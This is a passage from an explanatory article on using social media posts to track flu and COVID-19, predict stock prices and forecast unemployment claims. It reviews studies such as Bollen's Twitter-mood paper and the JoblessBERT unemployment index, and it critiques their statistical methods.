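| Chicago | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Cleveland | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Columbus | – | 0.01 | −0.24 | 0.87 |
| Fort Worth | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.85 | – |
| New York | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.55 | – |
| San Diego | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

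A low correlation between posts and clinic reports may mean that the clinic figures are bad. In Columbus, a city of over 800,000 people, usually no more than two clinics reported each week. Tweets had a correlation of −0.24 with those clinics' figures, but the same tweets had a correlation of 0.87 with emergency department visits. Aslam and colleagues found higher correlations with emergency data in most of the cities where they could compare the two. However, researchers who choose whichever benchmark fits best will overstate how well posts work.

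Some of the variation is probably chance. Each city had at most about 22 weekly figures for the second winter, and with 22 figures, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.76. Aslam and colleagues report that nearly all the differences between the classifier and the plain count were highly significant, including a fall from 0.81 to 0.76 in Detroit. They appear to have used the number of tweets as the sample size instead of the number of weeks, which makes small differences look far more certain than they are.

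Results also depend on the method. For New York in 2012–13, Nagel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between tweets and recorded illness. The city's health department tested Broniatowski and colleagues' system on the same winter, using data the researchers hadn't seen, and found a correlation of 0.88 with emergency visits. Even the researchers' simple keyword count reached 0.72. The two teams used different search words, ways of locating tweets and records of illness, so it's impossible to tell which of these accounts for most of the gap.

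Tweets also did not reliably give an early warning. Among the nine cities where Nagel and colleagues found a significant correlation, tweets peaked before clinic visits in five and at the same time or later in four. Their results for whooping cough were worse. An outbreak in Washington State was already declining when they began collecting tweets in June 2012, but tweets about it rose to a peak in July, after a CDC press release. Tweets from Portland, Oregon, matched Washington's cases better than tweets from Seattle did.

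The World Health Organization's flu programme reviewed this research in *Influenza surveillance systems using traditional and alternative sources of data* (Hammond, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It found seven studies that compared Twitter with traditional surveillance and called the evidence conflicting. Five reported strong correlations, and two reported weaker ones that varied by place. The five include Aslam and colleagues, whose correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.81 before filtering, so the results are probably more mixed than the count suggests. Findings were much more consistent among studies of electronic health records and among studies of volunteers who regularly report their symptoms.

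### Do tweets improve on past official data?

Flu activity usually changes gradually, so last week's clinic figure is already a good guide to this week's. Paul and colleagues tested whether tweets added anything to it. Their nowcast was

this week's flu = *a* × this week's infection tweets + *b* × last week's figure + *c* × the figure two weeks ago + *d* × the figure three weeks ago

They estimated the weights from two flu seasons and tested the formula on a third, repeating this so that each season served once as the test. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points of clinic visits, were:

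| Method | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past seasons | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| Tweets alone | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Past official figures | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Past official figures and tweets | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Estimates from tweets alone were much more accurate than assuming an average winter, which is further evidence that tweets track more than the season. But they were less accurate than estimates from past official figures in all three seasons. Combining the two gave the lowest error each season, on average about 30% lower than official figures alone. Adding tweets also improved forecasts, reducing the error four weeks ahead from 0.72 to 0.55 points.

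The researchers used the official figures that were available at the time. When they used the CDC's final, revised figures instead, tweets reduced the nowcast's error by only 6%. A baseline built on revised figures includes information that no forecaster would have had, so testing against it understates the value of tweets.

Santillana and colleagues, who included two members of the same team, compared tweets with other fast sources between 2013 and 2015. Past official figures alone gave a root mean squared error of 0.50 points, and adding tweets reduced it to 0.42. The error was 0.35 with visit records from a medical practice management company, 0.25 with Google Trends searches, and 0.18 with a model that combined all the sources.

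So tweets helped on this measure, but less than any of the other new sources. Adding them to past figures also reduced the share of weeks in which the estimate correctly predicted whether flu would rise or fall, from 68% to 62%. A health agency that already has fast clinic records would probably gain little from tweets, but they could be more useful where official data arrive later. In *A Case Study of the New York City 2012-2013 Influenza Season*, adding 14-day-old figures for emergency department visits did not significantly improve a daily model that already included infection tweets, though the researchers tested it on only one season.

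### COVID-19

The distinction between infection and awareness mattered even more for COVID-19, because almost everyone was talking about it. *Trend and Co-occurrence Network of COVID-19 Symptoms From Large-Scale Social Media Data* used about 950,000 tweets in which people in four countries reported their own symptoms. The weekly number of these tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with new cases, compared with 0.32 for all tweets about COVID-19.

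But a high correlation doesn't prove that a measure counts illness. In *Public Discourse Against Masks in the COVID-19 Era*, tweets opposing masks correlated at 0.77 with new cases between January and October 2020, and ran nine days ahead of them. People who complain about masks aren't reporting symptoms. They probably complained more when the epidemic was in the news and governments were tightening the rules, which tended to happen as cases rose.

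Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, tried to count infected people directly. They trained a language model on 115,000 hand-labelled tweets and used it to find 262,278 people who had reported having COVID-19, counting each person only once. The daily total led official case counts by about 7.6 days.

One of its largest peaks came on 2 October 2020, the day President Trump announced that he had tested positive, and it didn't correspond to a peak in cases. The researchers explain that his announcement prompted many other people to post about their own infections. Even a perfect classifier couldn't remove such a peak, because the posts may all be true. News affects when people disclose their own illnesses, as well as how much they talk about other people's.

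The lead over official counts also needs careful interpretation because those counts depended on testing. In the UK, personal reports of COVID-19 on Twitter began to rise sharply around the start of March 2020, while confirmed cases did so only in the middle or end of the month. *A chronological and geographical analysis of personal reports of COVID-19 on Twitter* notes that many of the early reports came when no testing was available. Posts can be especially useful when there is no testing, but researchers are also least able to check them then. HeiGIT's *Geosocial Media’s Early Warning Capabilities Across US County-Level Political Clusters*, a summary from a German research institute, reports that posts' value as an early warning also varied across six waves of COVID-19.

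Wastewater can also track COVID-19, and it doesn't depend on people getting tested or posting, because infected people shed the virus into sewers. In Ohio in the winter of 2023–24, the amount of virus in wastewater had a correlation of 0.88 with COVID-19 cases and 0.96 with positive tests, according to *Identification of Statewide Hotspots for Respiratory Disease Targets Using Wastewater Monitoring Data*. These correlations are as high as or higher than those for symptom tweets, but they come from one state and a different stage of the pandemic. A fair comparison would test posts and wastewater against the same cases in the same weeks.

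### Flu posts on Weibo in 2025

Language models have made it much easier to build an infection classifier. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) points out that a health team can now use one general model to classify posts in several languages, with little training data.

In *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this to Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They had the language model DeepSeek label 2,500 posts from Guangdong province, then used its labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. The classifier identified 30% of 99,158 posts from February to December 2025 as reports of the poster's own flu-like illness.

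The researchers compared week-to-week changes in these posts with changes in the share of flu-like visits at local clinics. The correlation was 0.52 for the classifier (95% range 0.27 to 0.71) and 0.48 for a keyword count (0.22 to 0.68). Gesualdo and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.98, but they compared levels over a season, which is a much easier test. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek on 85% of test posts, compared with 65% for keywords, but its correlation with flu-like visits was barely higher, and the two ranges overlap almost completely.

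Part of the reason may be how they calculated the index. They divided the number of illness reports by the number of posts collected that week, but they collected only posts containing flu-related words. Suppose 300 of 1,000 collected posts report an illness. If a news story then prompts another 1,000 posts that discuss flu without reporting an illness, the index falls from 300 per thousand to 150, although just as many people are ill. Dividing by all posts on the platform, as Broniatowski and colleagues did on Twitter, would avoid this.

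The Weibo index began its steep rise and peaked one week before the clinic figures did. That lead would be valuable if it happened every year, but it comes from a single wave, and the correlation was highest when the two series were compared without any delay. Chen and colleagues suggest that Guangdong's health agency could check for cases sooner when the index rises sharply, while continuing to rely on its clinics and laboratories. They say the index first needs testing in other seasons, with the alert threshold fixed in advance.

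## Can posts predict stock prices?

People who post about shares don't know tomorrow's price in the way that people who post about having flu know they are ill. Even so, *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2010) made one of the best-known claims about prediction from Twitter, that the calmness of tweets helped predict whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies' shares, would rise or fall. The predictions were about 87% accurate, but covered only 15 trading days. When other researchers repeated the study with tweets from the same months, they found a weak link that disappeared once they included earlier tweets. Newer studies find that posts often follow price changes and predict them only slightly, if at all.

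### Twitter mood and the Dow Jones

Bollen and colleagues collected 9.9 million tweets from 28 February to 19 December 2008. They kept only tweets in which people described themselves with phrases such as "I feel", "I'm" or "makes me", and dropped any with links. The tweets didn't have to mention shares or the economy.

The researchers scored each day's tweets in seven ways. One score was the ratio of positive to negative tweets, calculated with a word list called OpinionFinder. The other six measured moods they named Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. They built the word list for these moods by expanding a psychological questionnaire from 72 mood words to 964 terms, using phrases that often appear together on the web.

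They then used a Granger test, which asks whether past mood improves a prediction that already uses past prices. It compares two formulas:

today's change = *a* + *b*₁ × yesterday's change + … + *b*ₙ × the change *n* days ago

today's change = the same terms + *c*₁ × yesterday's mood + … + *c*ₙ × the mood *n* days ago

If the second formula fits better by more than chance would explain, statisticians say mood "Granger-causes" the index. The name is misleading because the test shows only that mood contains extra information about the index, not that it moves prices.

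Bollen and colleagues ran the test 49 times on data up to 3 November, once for each of the seven scores at each *n* from 1 to 7. Calm passed at the 5% level when *n* was 2, 3, 4 or 5, with p-values from 0.013 to 0.036. No other score passed at any *n*.

Four of the 49 tests passed, which is not far above the two or three expected by chance. All four were for Calm, but that is only weak corroboration because the tests share most of their data. Even with seven independent scores and just one lag, there is a 30% chance that at least one score passes by chance (1 − 0.95⁷).

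### What can 15 trading days show?

The famous accuracy figure comes from a separate test. The researchers trained a neural network on data up to 28 November, using the index's last three values, with or without mood scores from the same days. They tested it on 1 to 19 December:

| Added to past prices | Days correct, out of 15 | Accuracy (%) | Average error (% of index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 73.3 | 1.94 |
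| OpinionFinder | 11 | 73.3 | 1.95 |
| Calm | 13 | 86.7 | 1.83 |
| Calm and Alert | 9 | 60.0 | 2.03 |
| Calm and Sure | 7 | 46.7 | 2.13 |
| Calm and Vital | 9 | 60.0 | 2.05 |
| Calm and Kind | 11 | 73.3 | 1.85 |
| Calm and Happy | 12 | 80.0 | 1.79 |

The paper's abstract gives the accuracy as 87.6%, and news reports repeated that number. It must be a mistake, since 13 correct days out of 15 is 86.7% and 14 correct days is 93.3%.

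Fifteen coin tosses can come out in 32,768 ways. Of these, 105 match the market on exactly 13 days, 15 on 14 days and one on all 15. A coin therefore has a 0.37% chance (121/32,768) of doing at least as well as Calm. With eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one such success rises to 2.9% (1 − 0.9963⁸). The eight rows in the table aren't independent, because they all use the same days and prices, so their real figure is probably lower.

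Bollen and colleagues calculated a similar figure, 3.4%, in a different way. They allowed for the roughly 11 test windows of this length in their data, but not for the eight sets of inputs. Trying all 8 sets in all 11 windows would give about 88 attempts and, if the attempts were independent, a 28% chance of at least one success by luck. The researchers said they chose December because prices had stabilised and no unusual events occurred. But a method that works for three quiet weeks may not work at other times.

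The result should be compared with the network's accuracy from prices alone, not with a coin toss. The network got 11 of the 15 days right (73.3%) using only prices, and adding Calm raised that to 13. A method that is right 73.3% of the time would get 13 or more days right in about 19% of such tests.

Any real ability to predict a large stock market is likely to be much smaller than this. A researcher would need about 780 trading days, or just over three years, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that is right 55% of the time from coin flips.

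### Repeating the study

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, bought from Twitter the surviving tweets from 2007 and 2008 that contained the same phrases and no links. They estimated that these included 90% of the original data. They didn't have Bollen's program for scoring Calm, and their requests for help brought no meaningful response. So they built two measures from lists of composed and anxious words. One of them looked much like the published chart of Calm, and these are its p-values in the Granger test:

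| Days of past mood | Original period, from February 2008 | Extended period, from July 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

Within the original period there was some sign of a link, but only the five-day test was significant at the 5% level. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because Lachanski and Pav tried three ways of handling weekends and reported the lowest p-value each time. No test was significant in the extended period, and their other measure wasn't significant in either period.

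Twitter was still small in 2007, so the early mood scores were probably noisy. That noise could hide a real link, but it can't explain the results of the second test, which covered 40 trading days in November and December 2008. A linear model trained on the extended period got 24 days right without mood and 25 with it. A more flexible model got 27 right without mood and 23 with it. When trained on the original period instead, the linear model got the same number of days right with or without mood, and the flexible model got two more right with it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

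Adding mood did reduce the root mean squared error in all four comparisons. The flexible models improved most, but even with mood they were less accurate than the linear models without it. In the linear models, the error fell from 273.5 to 272.7 points and from 273.3 to 264.3, too little to help a trader much.

Lachanski and Pav also found a possible flaw in how Bollen's team had standardised the scores. The team expressed each day's mood relative to an average that included the days after it. Suppose mood only reflects how the market did that day. If shares rise on Tuesday, Tuesday's good mood raises the average, which lowers Monday's score. Monday's score is then related to Tuesday's prices, even though nobody knew those prices on Monday. If the average includes four days on either side, a mood that perfectly followed the market's daily changes would have a correlation of about −0.12 with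 the next day's change.

It isn't clear whether this affected the original result. Bollen and colleagues say they used unstandardised scores for the neural network, but they don't say which scores they used for the Granger tests. Standardising the scores this way also produces a negative correlation, whereas they describe Calm and the index as moving in the same direction. Lachanski and Pav still found no significant link when they standardised their own scores this way.

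Nobody else has been able to test the exact Calm score from the original study, so the replication can't rule out that the score contained some information. But if public calm predicted share prices, a similar measure built from nearly the same tweets should have shown this more clearly.

### The Twitter hedge fund

Derwent Capital Markets, a London firm run by Paul Hawtin, set up a hedge fund to trade on the idea, with Bollen as an adviser. Institutional Investor reported in May 2011 that the fund had begun trading and aimed to return 15 to 20% a year, and that Hawtin said he had raised $40 million. *Derwent Capital's 'Twitter fund' sees negative sentiment and expects downturn* (Bischoff, 2011) gives the official start as 1 July and reports the firm's claim that it had predicted the Dow's daily direction with 80 to 90% accuracy in a six-month trial.

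The fund closed after about a month. The Next Web's *That Twitter-based hedge fund?* (2012) reports that Hawtin told the Financial Times it had returned 1.86% in that time, more than the market and the average hedge fund. He blamed the closure on the market turmoil of August 2011 and told Institutional Investor that the turmoil had made investors "completely risk-averse".

The company later built a trading platform for individuals and put itself up for auction in February 2013. Bidding closed at £120,000, against a guide price of almost £5 million, and the bids were not binding, according to IR Impact's *DCM Capital auctions itself online* (2013). The auction was for this later business, though accounts of the fund's failure sometimes include it.

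One month of trading, with a return of 1.86%, is too little to show whether the method worked, although Pav has argued that the fund's early closure suggests the original results were wrong. His stronger argument uses the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return above a safe interest rate, divided by how much that return varies. Pav calculated that predicting the Dow's direction with 86.7% accuracy would give a ratio above 8, while the ratio for the US stock market as a whole has historically been 0.3 to 0.5. A few hundred mood words are very unlikely to produce such a result.

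### Why would a working signal stop working?

Suppose calm tweets reliably predict that a share now priced at $100 will be worth $102 in three days. Traders who know this will buy today, pushing the price towards $102. The price will then rise on the same day as the calm tweets, and anyone who acts on them tomorrow will be too late. Any remaining gap between the price and $102 should be too small to cover the cost and risk of trading.

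When traders find a way to predict a share price, their trades change it, so the price already reflects much of what they can learn from public posts. Opinion and illness don't react to prediction this way. A health agency can count flu tweets every day without changing how many people have flu.

This erosion can't explain why the Twitter mood result failed to replicate, because Lachanski and Pav used tweets and prices from 2007 and 2008, two years before traders learned of the idea from the paper.

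Stock prices are also hard to predict from posts because the people who post have little influence on them. Phillips and colleagues point out that social media users don't resemble the people who trade, and that traders often hide what they are doing. A retired teacher's tweet counts as much as a pension fund manager's, even though the fund manager trades far more money.

A pattern that predicts stock prices can persist if trading on it costs more than it earns. Timm Sprenger and Isabell Welpe, who also worked on the 2009 German election study, analysed nearly 250,000 tweets about large US companies. They reported that an investor could have earned up to 15% in six months by betting on the three shares with the most favourable tweets and against the three with the least favourable. But the best strategy was to hold each share for only one day. A 15% return over about 126 trading days is 0.11%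 a day, so if that figure is before trading costs, daily costs of the same size would cancel it.

### Do posts lead prices or follow them?

Bollen's earlier research suggests that mood often follows events. Bollen, Pepe and Mao (2009), in *Modeling public mood and emotion*, found that political, cultural and economic events immediately affected the mood of tweets in late 2008.

*Market Signals from Social Media* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used much more data, from 2013 to 2021. It combined millions of posts about individual companies on Twitter and two investor platforms, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha, into a daily measure of optimism about shares. Optimism was high after the market had risen for about five days, and the market lost nearly all of that gain over the next 20 days. The posts showed no trend before sharp market moves of at least 2%. Optimism dropped after sharp falls but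 barely changed after sharp rises.

Posts mainly followed prices, but they could still help predict them, because high optimism was a sign that a price rise might reverse. Cookson and colleagues simulated a trading strategy based on optimism and the number of posts, using only earlier data for each forecast. It earned 4.6% a year above the safe interest rate, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2.

This result is much more credible than the one from 2008 because it covers 2,246 trading days. The posts may not account for all of the profit, however, because the forecasts also used recent returns and volatility. The profit is about 0.02% a day before trading costs. Trading a fund that tracks the whole market is cheap, so some profit might remain after those costs. Smoothing the strategy's positions over five days should reduce trading, and the smoothed version still earned 3.8%.

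### Scoring posts with language models

Cookson and colleagues didn't use a language model. Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani (2026), in *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria*, tested whether reading posts more accurately gives better predictions, using 70,500 X posts about companies that shareholders had sued. They compared the language model Claude Haiku with four older tools. Claude agreed most closely with a human annotator (κ = 0.74), compared with 0.45 for Twitter-roBERTa and 0.17 for VADER.

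Its scores were only weakly related to share prices. More negative posts went with lower returns, after allowing for the market as a whole, but the correlation was only −0.08 on the same day and between −0.02 and −0.04 on the next. A correlation of −0.04 accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. Twitter-roBERTa's same-day correlation was about as strong, although it agreed less with the human. FinBERT, a tool trained on financial news, agreed with the human barely more than by chance, yet one version of its score had the strongest correlation with the next day's returns. That ranking changed when the researchers compared all the tools on the same days.

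Aravinthakshan and colleagues also found that the posts were related to returns on earlier days, so some of the apparent prediction may come from people reacting to price falls already under way. Posts by news accounts had the strongest relationship with returns, at −0.26, compared with −0.08 for ordinary investors. This suggests that the posts were partly passing on news. The researchers don't claim that anyone could trade profitably on the results.

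Meme stocks are shares whose prices soar when small investors promote them online. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) found almost no relationship between VADER scores and these stocks' returns within five trading days either way, even though posts should predict them more easily because many of the people posting are also buying. An index built with a language model did better for the cinema chain AMC, but mainly on the same day, and the relationship reversed at the next lag. The index did not predict returns consistently across stocks.

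*Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment* (2025) also tested whether Reddit posts could predict AMC's stock price. The number of emojis in the posts seemed to predict the price, with a p-value of 0.007 in a Granger test. After the researchers transformed both series to remove trends, the p-value rose to 0.18.

Language models also create a new way for hindsight to bias a test. A model from 2024 may have been trained on reports that a company collapsed in 2021. If a researcher uses it to score posts from 2020, it may rate an ambiguous post about that company more negatively than a reader would have at the time. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) cites an argument by Lopez-Lira and colleagues that a model is suitable for prediction only if its training data exclude the test period, which researchers can rarely verify because developers don't disclose the data.

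Aravinthakshan and colleagues tested whether Claude had memorized the outcomes by comparing old lawsuits with recent ones. If it had, its scores should have matched returns better for the old cases. The same-day correlation was −0.081 for cases from 2002 to 2021 and −0.090 for those from 2024 and 2025. This shows no sign of an advantage for the old cases, though the researchers say it doesn't rule one out.

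A more reliable solution is to train models only on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) tested such models on 61,290 cases from 2014 to 2024, and their ratings of news headlines still predicted the next day's returns. But headlines can report something investors don't yet know, whereas many posts only react to the news.

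## Can posts measure unemployment?

People who lose their jobs sometimes say so online. In 2014, University of Michigan researchers published an index built from phrases such as "lost my job". It tracked US claims for unemployment benefits from 2011 until mid-2014, then stopped matching them. JoblessBERT, a newer classifier, recognises many more of these posts and has produced some of the best results of any measure built from tweets. It reduced the error of claims forecasts for 2020 to 2022 by more than half, although the researchers ran this test after that period had ended and the forecasts also used official data.

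### Claims, job losses and unemployment

Most of this research uses initial claims, the number of applications for unemployment insurance in a given week, as its benchmark. Claims are a full count rather than a survey, and the US Department of Labor publishes them on the Thursday after the week ends. In *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows* (2014), Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues chose claims partly because they had only 28 months of tweets. The official monthly unemployment rate would have given them about 28 figures to compare with, whereas weekly claims gave them about 120.

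But claims can miss many job losses. The Joint Economic Committee's *Thursday's Initial Unemployment Claims Will Be Key for Estimating*, a US congressional document from March 2020, notes that claims leave out people who are ineligible or can't get through on jammed phone lines. *Labor Markets During the COVID-19 Crisis* used a large household survey to estimate that 20 million Americans had lost their jobs by 6 April 2020, far more than claims implied. Yet it estimated that the unemployment rate rose by only about 2 percentage points, because many of these people weren't looking for work, as the official definition of unemployment generally requires. Someone who tweets "I lost my job" may therefore never file a claim or count as unemployed.

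### The Michigan index

Antenucci and colleagues had 19.3 billion tweets, roughly 10% of all tweets posted from July 2011 to early November 2013. In preliminary work, they used a computer to search for phrases whose frequency matched weekly unemployment figures. None of the 100 best matches had any plausible connection to unemployment. With about a billion four-word phrases appearing at least 20 times in the tweets, many would match a short series by chance.

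The researchers chose phrases by judgement instead, then read some of the matching tweets. They dropped "lost * work", where the asterisk stands for any word or words, because it matched complaints that a computer had "lost all my work". They also dropped "sacked" and "let go", which were far too common to be mostly about jobs, leaving ten groups of phrases.

The researchers combined the ten weekly counts using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the counts rise and fall together. Each week, they fitted a straight line relating this sum to the claims published so far, then used the line to estimate the current week's claims.

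Tweets alone accounted for 53% of the variation in claims over the whole period, compared with 57% for the previous week's claims and 64% for the consensus forecast (the median of about 50 economists' forecasts). Tweets and the consensus together accounted for 66%. These percentages make all three predictors look better than they are, because claims and tweets both drifted downwards over the period.

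The economists' errors are a better test because they don't share that trend. The index explained about 15% of the variance in those errors when the researchers used the first published claims, and 19% when they used figures revised a week later. Variance is based on squared errors, so removing 15 to 20% of it would make the typical error only 8 to 11% smaller. Even so, the gain suggests that the tweets contained information the economists didn't have.

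The index also avoided at least one error in the official data. In September 2013, reported claims in California fell by about 25,000 because of a holiday and a computer update, and the index showed no such fall. The University of Michigan's *Twitter, Big Data, and Job Numbers* claims that whenever the two differed, the index was more accurate than the government's numbers, but one data-processing problem isn't enough evidence for that. The index also spiked in 2011 when claims did not, and Antenucci and colleagues offer little evidence that job losses really rose then.

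The index began to diverge from actual claims in mid-2014 and had not resumed tracking them when Conrad and colleagues described the failure in 2019. Antenucci and colleagues had warned that rapid changes in how people use social media could make the relationship unstable. They hoped that refitting the line every week would deal with this, but it evidently wasn't enough.

### From phrases to classifiers

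Economists at the US Federal Reserve Board returned to the idea, using a neural network to identify tweets about job loss. *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time* (Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting measure tracked job loss well during the pandemic, when unemployment claims were an imperfect guide. It also helped predict official monthly figures for people becoming unemployed, even after the economists accounted for weekly claims. The tweets therefore added information beyond the claims data, which other researchers use as their benchmark.

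*Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?* (Lee, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter category, counting only posts in which people said they were unemployed. Such posts are rare. In the Michigan data, "lost my job" and its variants appeared in about 3 tweets per million.

To find enough examples, Lee and colleagues first selected tweets containing expressions related to work, such as "laid off" or "anyone hiring". Paid online workers labelled 4,506 of them according to whether the author seemed to be unemployed. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels, used it to choose more tweets for people to label, and trained it again. This method, called active learning, focuses the labelling on the most informative tweets. After 13 rounds they had 8,838 labelled tweets, which they used to train the final version of JoblessBERT.

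JoblessBERT found more disclosures of unemployment than a list of 75 phrases, such as "I just lost my job" and "I'm unemployed". It found 76.5% of the real disclosures (its recall), compared with 29.3% for the list. Both methods had a precision of 93.1%, meaning that 93.1% of the tweets they accepted were real disclosures. JoblessBERT also recognises misspellings and slang such as "needa job", which a researcher writing a list would probably not think of.

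In the full collection, JoblessBERT found nearly 13 times as many unemployed users as the list did. Its higher recall on the test tweets would account for only about 2.6 times as many. The labelled test tweets may have contained an unusually large share of standard phrases, or JoblessBERT may have accepted more false positives outside the test. Either way, the precision and recall figures may not apply to Twitter as a whole.

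*Supplementary Information for Can Social Media Reliably Estimate Unemployment?*, by Lee, Tonneau and colleagues, gives examples of how the model scores statements that a word count would not distinguish. On a scale from 0 to 1, "I am unemployed" scores 0.99, "My brother doesn't have a job" scores 0.23, and "crazy how high the unemployment rate is" scores 0.01.

### Turning disclosures into a forecast

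Lee and colleagues calculated a daily index from 31.5 million users whose profiles gave a US location:

index = users who disclosed being unemployed in the last seven days / users who posted anything in the last seven days

A second version weighted groups of users so that their mix of ages, genders and states matched official figures for the labour force.

The main paper describes tweets from January 2020 to December 2022, but the forecasting model also needed an index for 2016 to 2019, the years used to train it. According to the supplement, the researchers also collected older tweets from the US users they had found, for a total of 15.7 billion tweets posted between January 2009 and December 2022. They could then apply the same calculation to earlier years. Accounts and tweets deleted before the collection would be missing, so the index for 2016 may differ from one calculated in 2016.

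The forecast combined the index with official data:

predicted claims = constant + *a* × index + *b* × claims in earlier weeks + *c* × consensus forecast

The formula includes several values of the index and of past claims, with a separate weight for each day or week. The baseline, called the consensus model, uses the same formula without the index. For each prediction, the researchers used only the claims and consensus forecasts available that day. They re-estimated the weights every week from the previous four years of data.

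They tested the models on all 156 weeks from 2020 to 2022, with forecasts starting two weeks before the official release. Adding tweets reduced the average root mean squared error by these amounts:

| Twitter index | With demographic weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 75-phrase list | 28.5% | 29.1% |
| JoblessBERT | 54.3% | 38.6% |

Even without demographic weights, JoblessBERT reduced the error by more than a third. The weighted version was about as accurate two weeks before the release as the baseline was at the end of the week being measured, when the baseline had much newer official data. Weighting didn't help the phrase list, possibly because the list found too few people to divide into 408 groups by age, gender and state.

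A few extraordinary weeks strongly affect these averages. In the week ending 21 March 2020, the baseline missed by 2.57 million claims. Because the errors are squared, that week counts as much as 100 weeks with misses of 257,000, which is about the number of claims Americans filed per week before the pandemic.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the advantage depended on the crisis. JoblessBERT beat the baseline in each of the three years, and its error was only 15% higher in the periods when people searched least for "unemployment" on Google than when they searched most. It still improved the forecasts when the baseline included Google searches. So the gain doesn't come only from spring 2020, though the overall figure of 54.3% probably overstates the gain in an ordinary month.

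The results were weaker for smaller places. Compared with models based on past claims, the forecasts had 36.2% less error for states and 23.0% less for cities. The city forecasts still missed much of the variation in claims. On the day before the official release, their average error was 0.73 standard deviations, while always predicting a city's average would give an error of 1. The forecasts were similarly accurate for ten cities that publish claims rarely or irregularly, where an estimate would be most useful, but those forecasts relied on claims for the whole state.

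Sample size also mattered. Dropping half the users at random made the national forecasts 44.3% less accurate. Keeping the half most likely to disclose unemployment, based on characteristics such as age, state and how often they posted, made the forecasts only 13.1% less accurate.

### The week ending 21 March 2020

On Friday 20 March, with two days of the week left, the consensus model predicted 327,200 claims. The model with the phrase list predicted 2.32 million, and the one with JoblessBERT predicted 2.66 million. The actual number was 2.9 million. By the following Wednesday, the day before the official release, the JoblessBERT model's prediction had reached 2.8 million. The consensus model still predicted 327,200, because it used only the economists' forecasts as of Friday morning.

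Some economists were much closer than the median. Goldman Sachs predicted 2.25 million, as reported in Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs warns coronavirus pandemic led to 'unprecedented surge' in jobless claims*. According to Financial Advisor's *U.S. Jobless Claims Could Exceed 2 Million, Goldman Says*, that note came out late on Thursday, and Bank of America projected 3 million on Friday. The banks were forecasting the headline number, which allows for normal seasonal changes and came out at 3.28 million, as Michigan Public (2020) reported. Lee and colleagues used the unadjusted number, so each forecast should be compared with its own target:

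| Forecast | Predicted claims (millions) | Actual claims (millions) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus model | 0.33 | 2.90 | −89% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.25 | 3.28 | −31% |
| Model with phrase list | 2.32 | 2.90 | −20% |
| Model with JoblessBERT | 2.66 | 2.90 | −8% |
| Bank of America | 3.00 | 3.28 | −9% |

JoblessBERT did about as well as the better of the two banks. Goldman's economists drew on reports from the states, and other signs of the surge were public. For example, CNN (2020) reported that New York's labour department had received 159,000 calls before noon on Thursday, compared with about 10,000 on a normal day. But the two banks' forecasts made the news because they were dramatic, and a reader at the time could not have known which bank to trust. A method that produces a number every week avoids that problem.

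JoblessBERT didn't exist yet that week, though. Lee and colleagues trained it on tweets posted before December 2020, which people labelled between January and July 2021. Some of its training examples may have come from the same pandemic layoffs it was later tested on. The phrase list is better evidence of what was possible at the time, since it needed no training and resembled lists from earlier research.

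JoblessBERT's accuracy was probably partly luck too. Its training data came almost entirely from 2016 to 2019, when claims were far below 2.9 million. A formula that works in normal years can be badly wrong when its inputs are far outside their usual range, and we can't tell from one week how often the model would get this close.

The index might also have helped officials spot a mistake. In May 2020, Connecticut's reported claims jumped from 36,148 to 298,680 in a week, before the state corrected the second figure to 30,046. JoblessBERT showed no jump. Like the California case in 2013, this suggests that tweets have a modest but practical use in identifying official figures that need checking.

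### Why might counting people work better than scoring tone?

The tone of "jobs" tweets failed to track consumer confidence, but a self-disclosure measure has a much more direct connection to its target. Roughly,

index = share of users who are unemployed × share of unemployed users who say so that week

Suppose 5% of users are unemployed and 0.2% of them mention it in a given week. The index is then 100 users per million. If unemployment doubles to 10% and the same share of unemployed users mention it, the index doubles to 200 per million. A tone score has no such connection to consumer confidence. Employers' advertisements can raise the score, and nobody can say in advance how much it should change when confidence falls by a tenth.

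This also helps explain how a model trained in quiet years could come close in March 2020. If ten times as many people lose their jobs, about ten times as many can tweet about it. Researchers can also check whether a tweet discloses a job loss by reading it, but they can't tell from a cheerful tweet about jobs what its author would tell a pollster about the economy.

The index can mislead because the second part of the formula, the share of unemployed users who post about being unemployed, can change. If that share rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, the index rises by half even if nobody has lost a job. Antenucci and colleagues found a sign that the share does vary. Official claims peak around the new year and in summer, but tweets about job loss had no matching peaks. They suggested that people don't tweet about losing a job they expected to end, such as seasonal work. Lee and colleagues note that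 well-publicised layoffs at technology companies probably encouraged more people to disclose their own unemployment during the test period.

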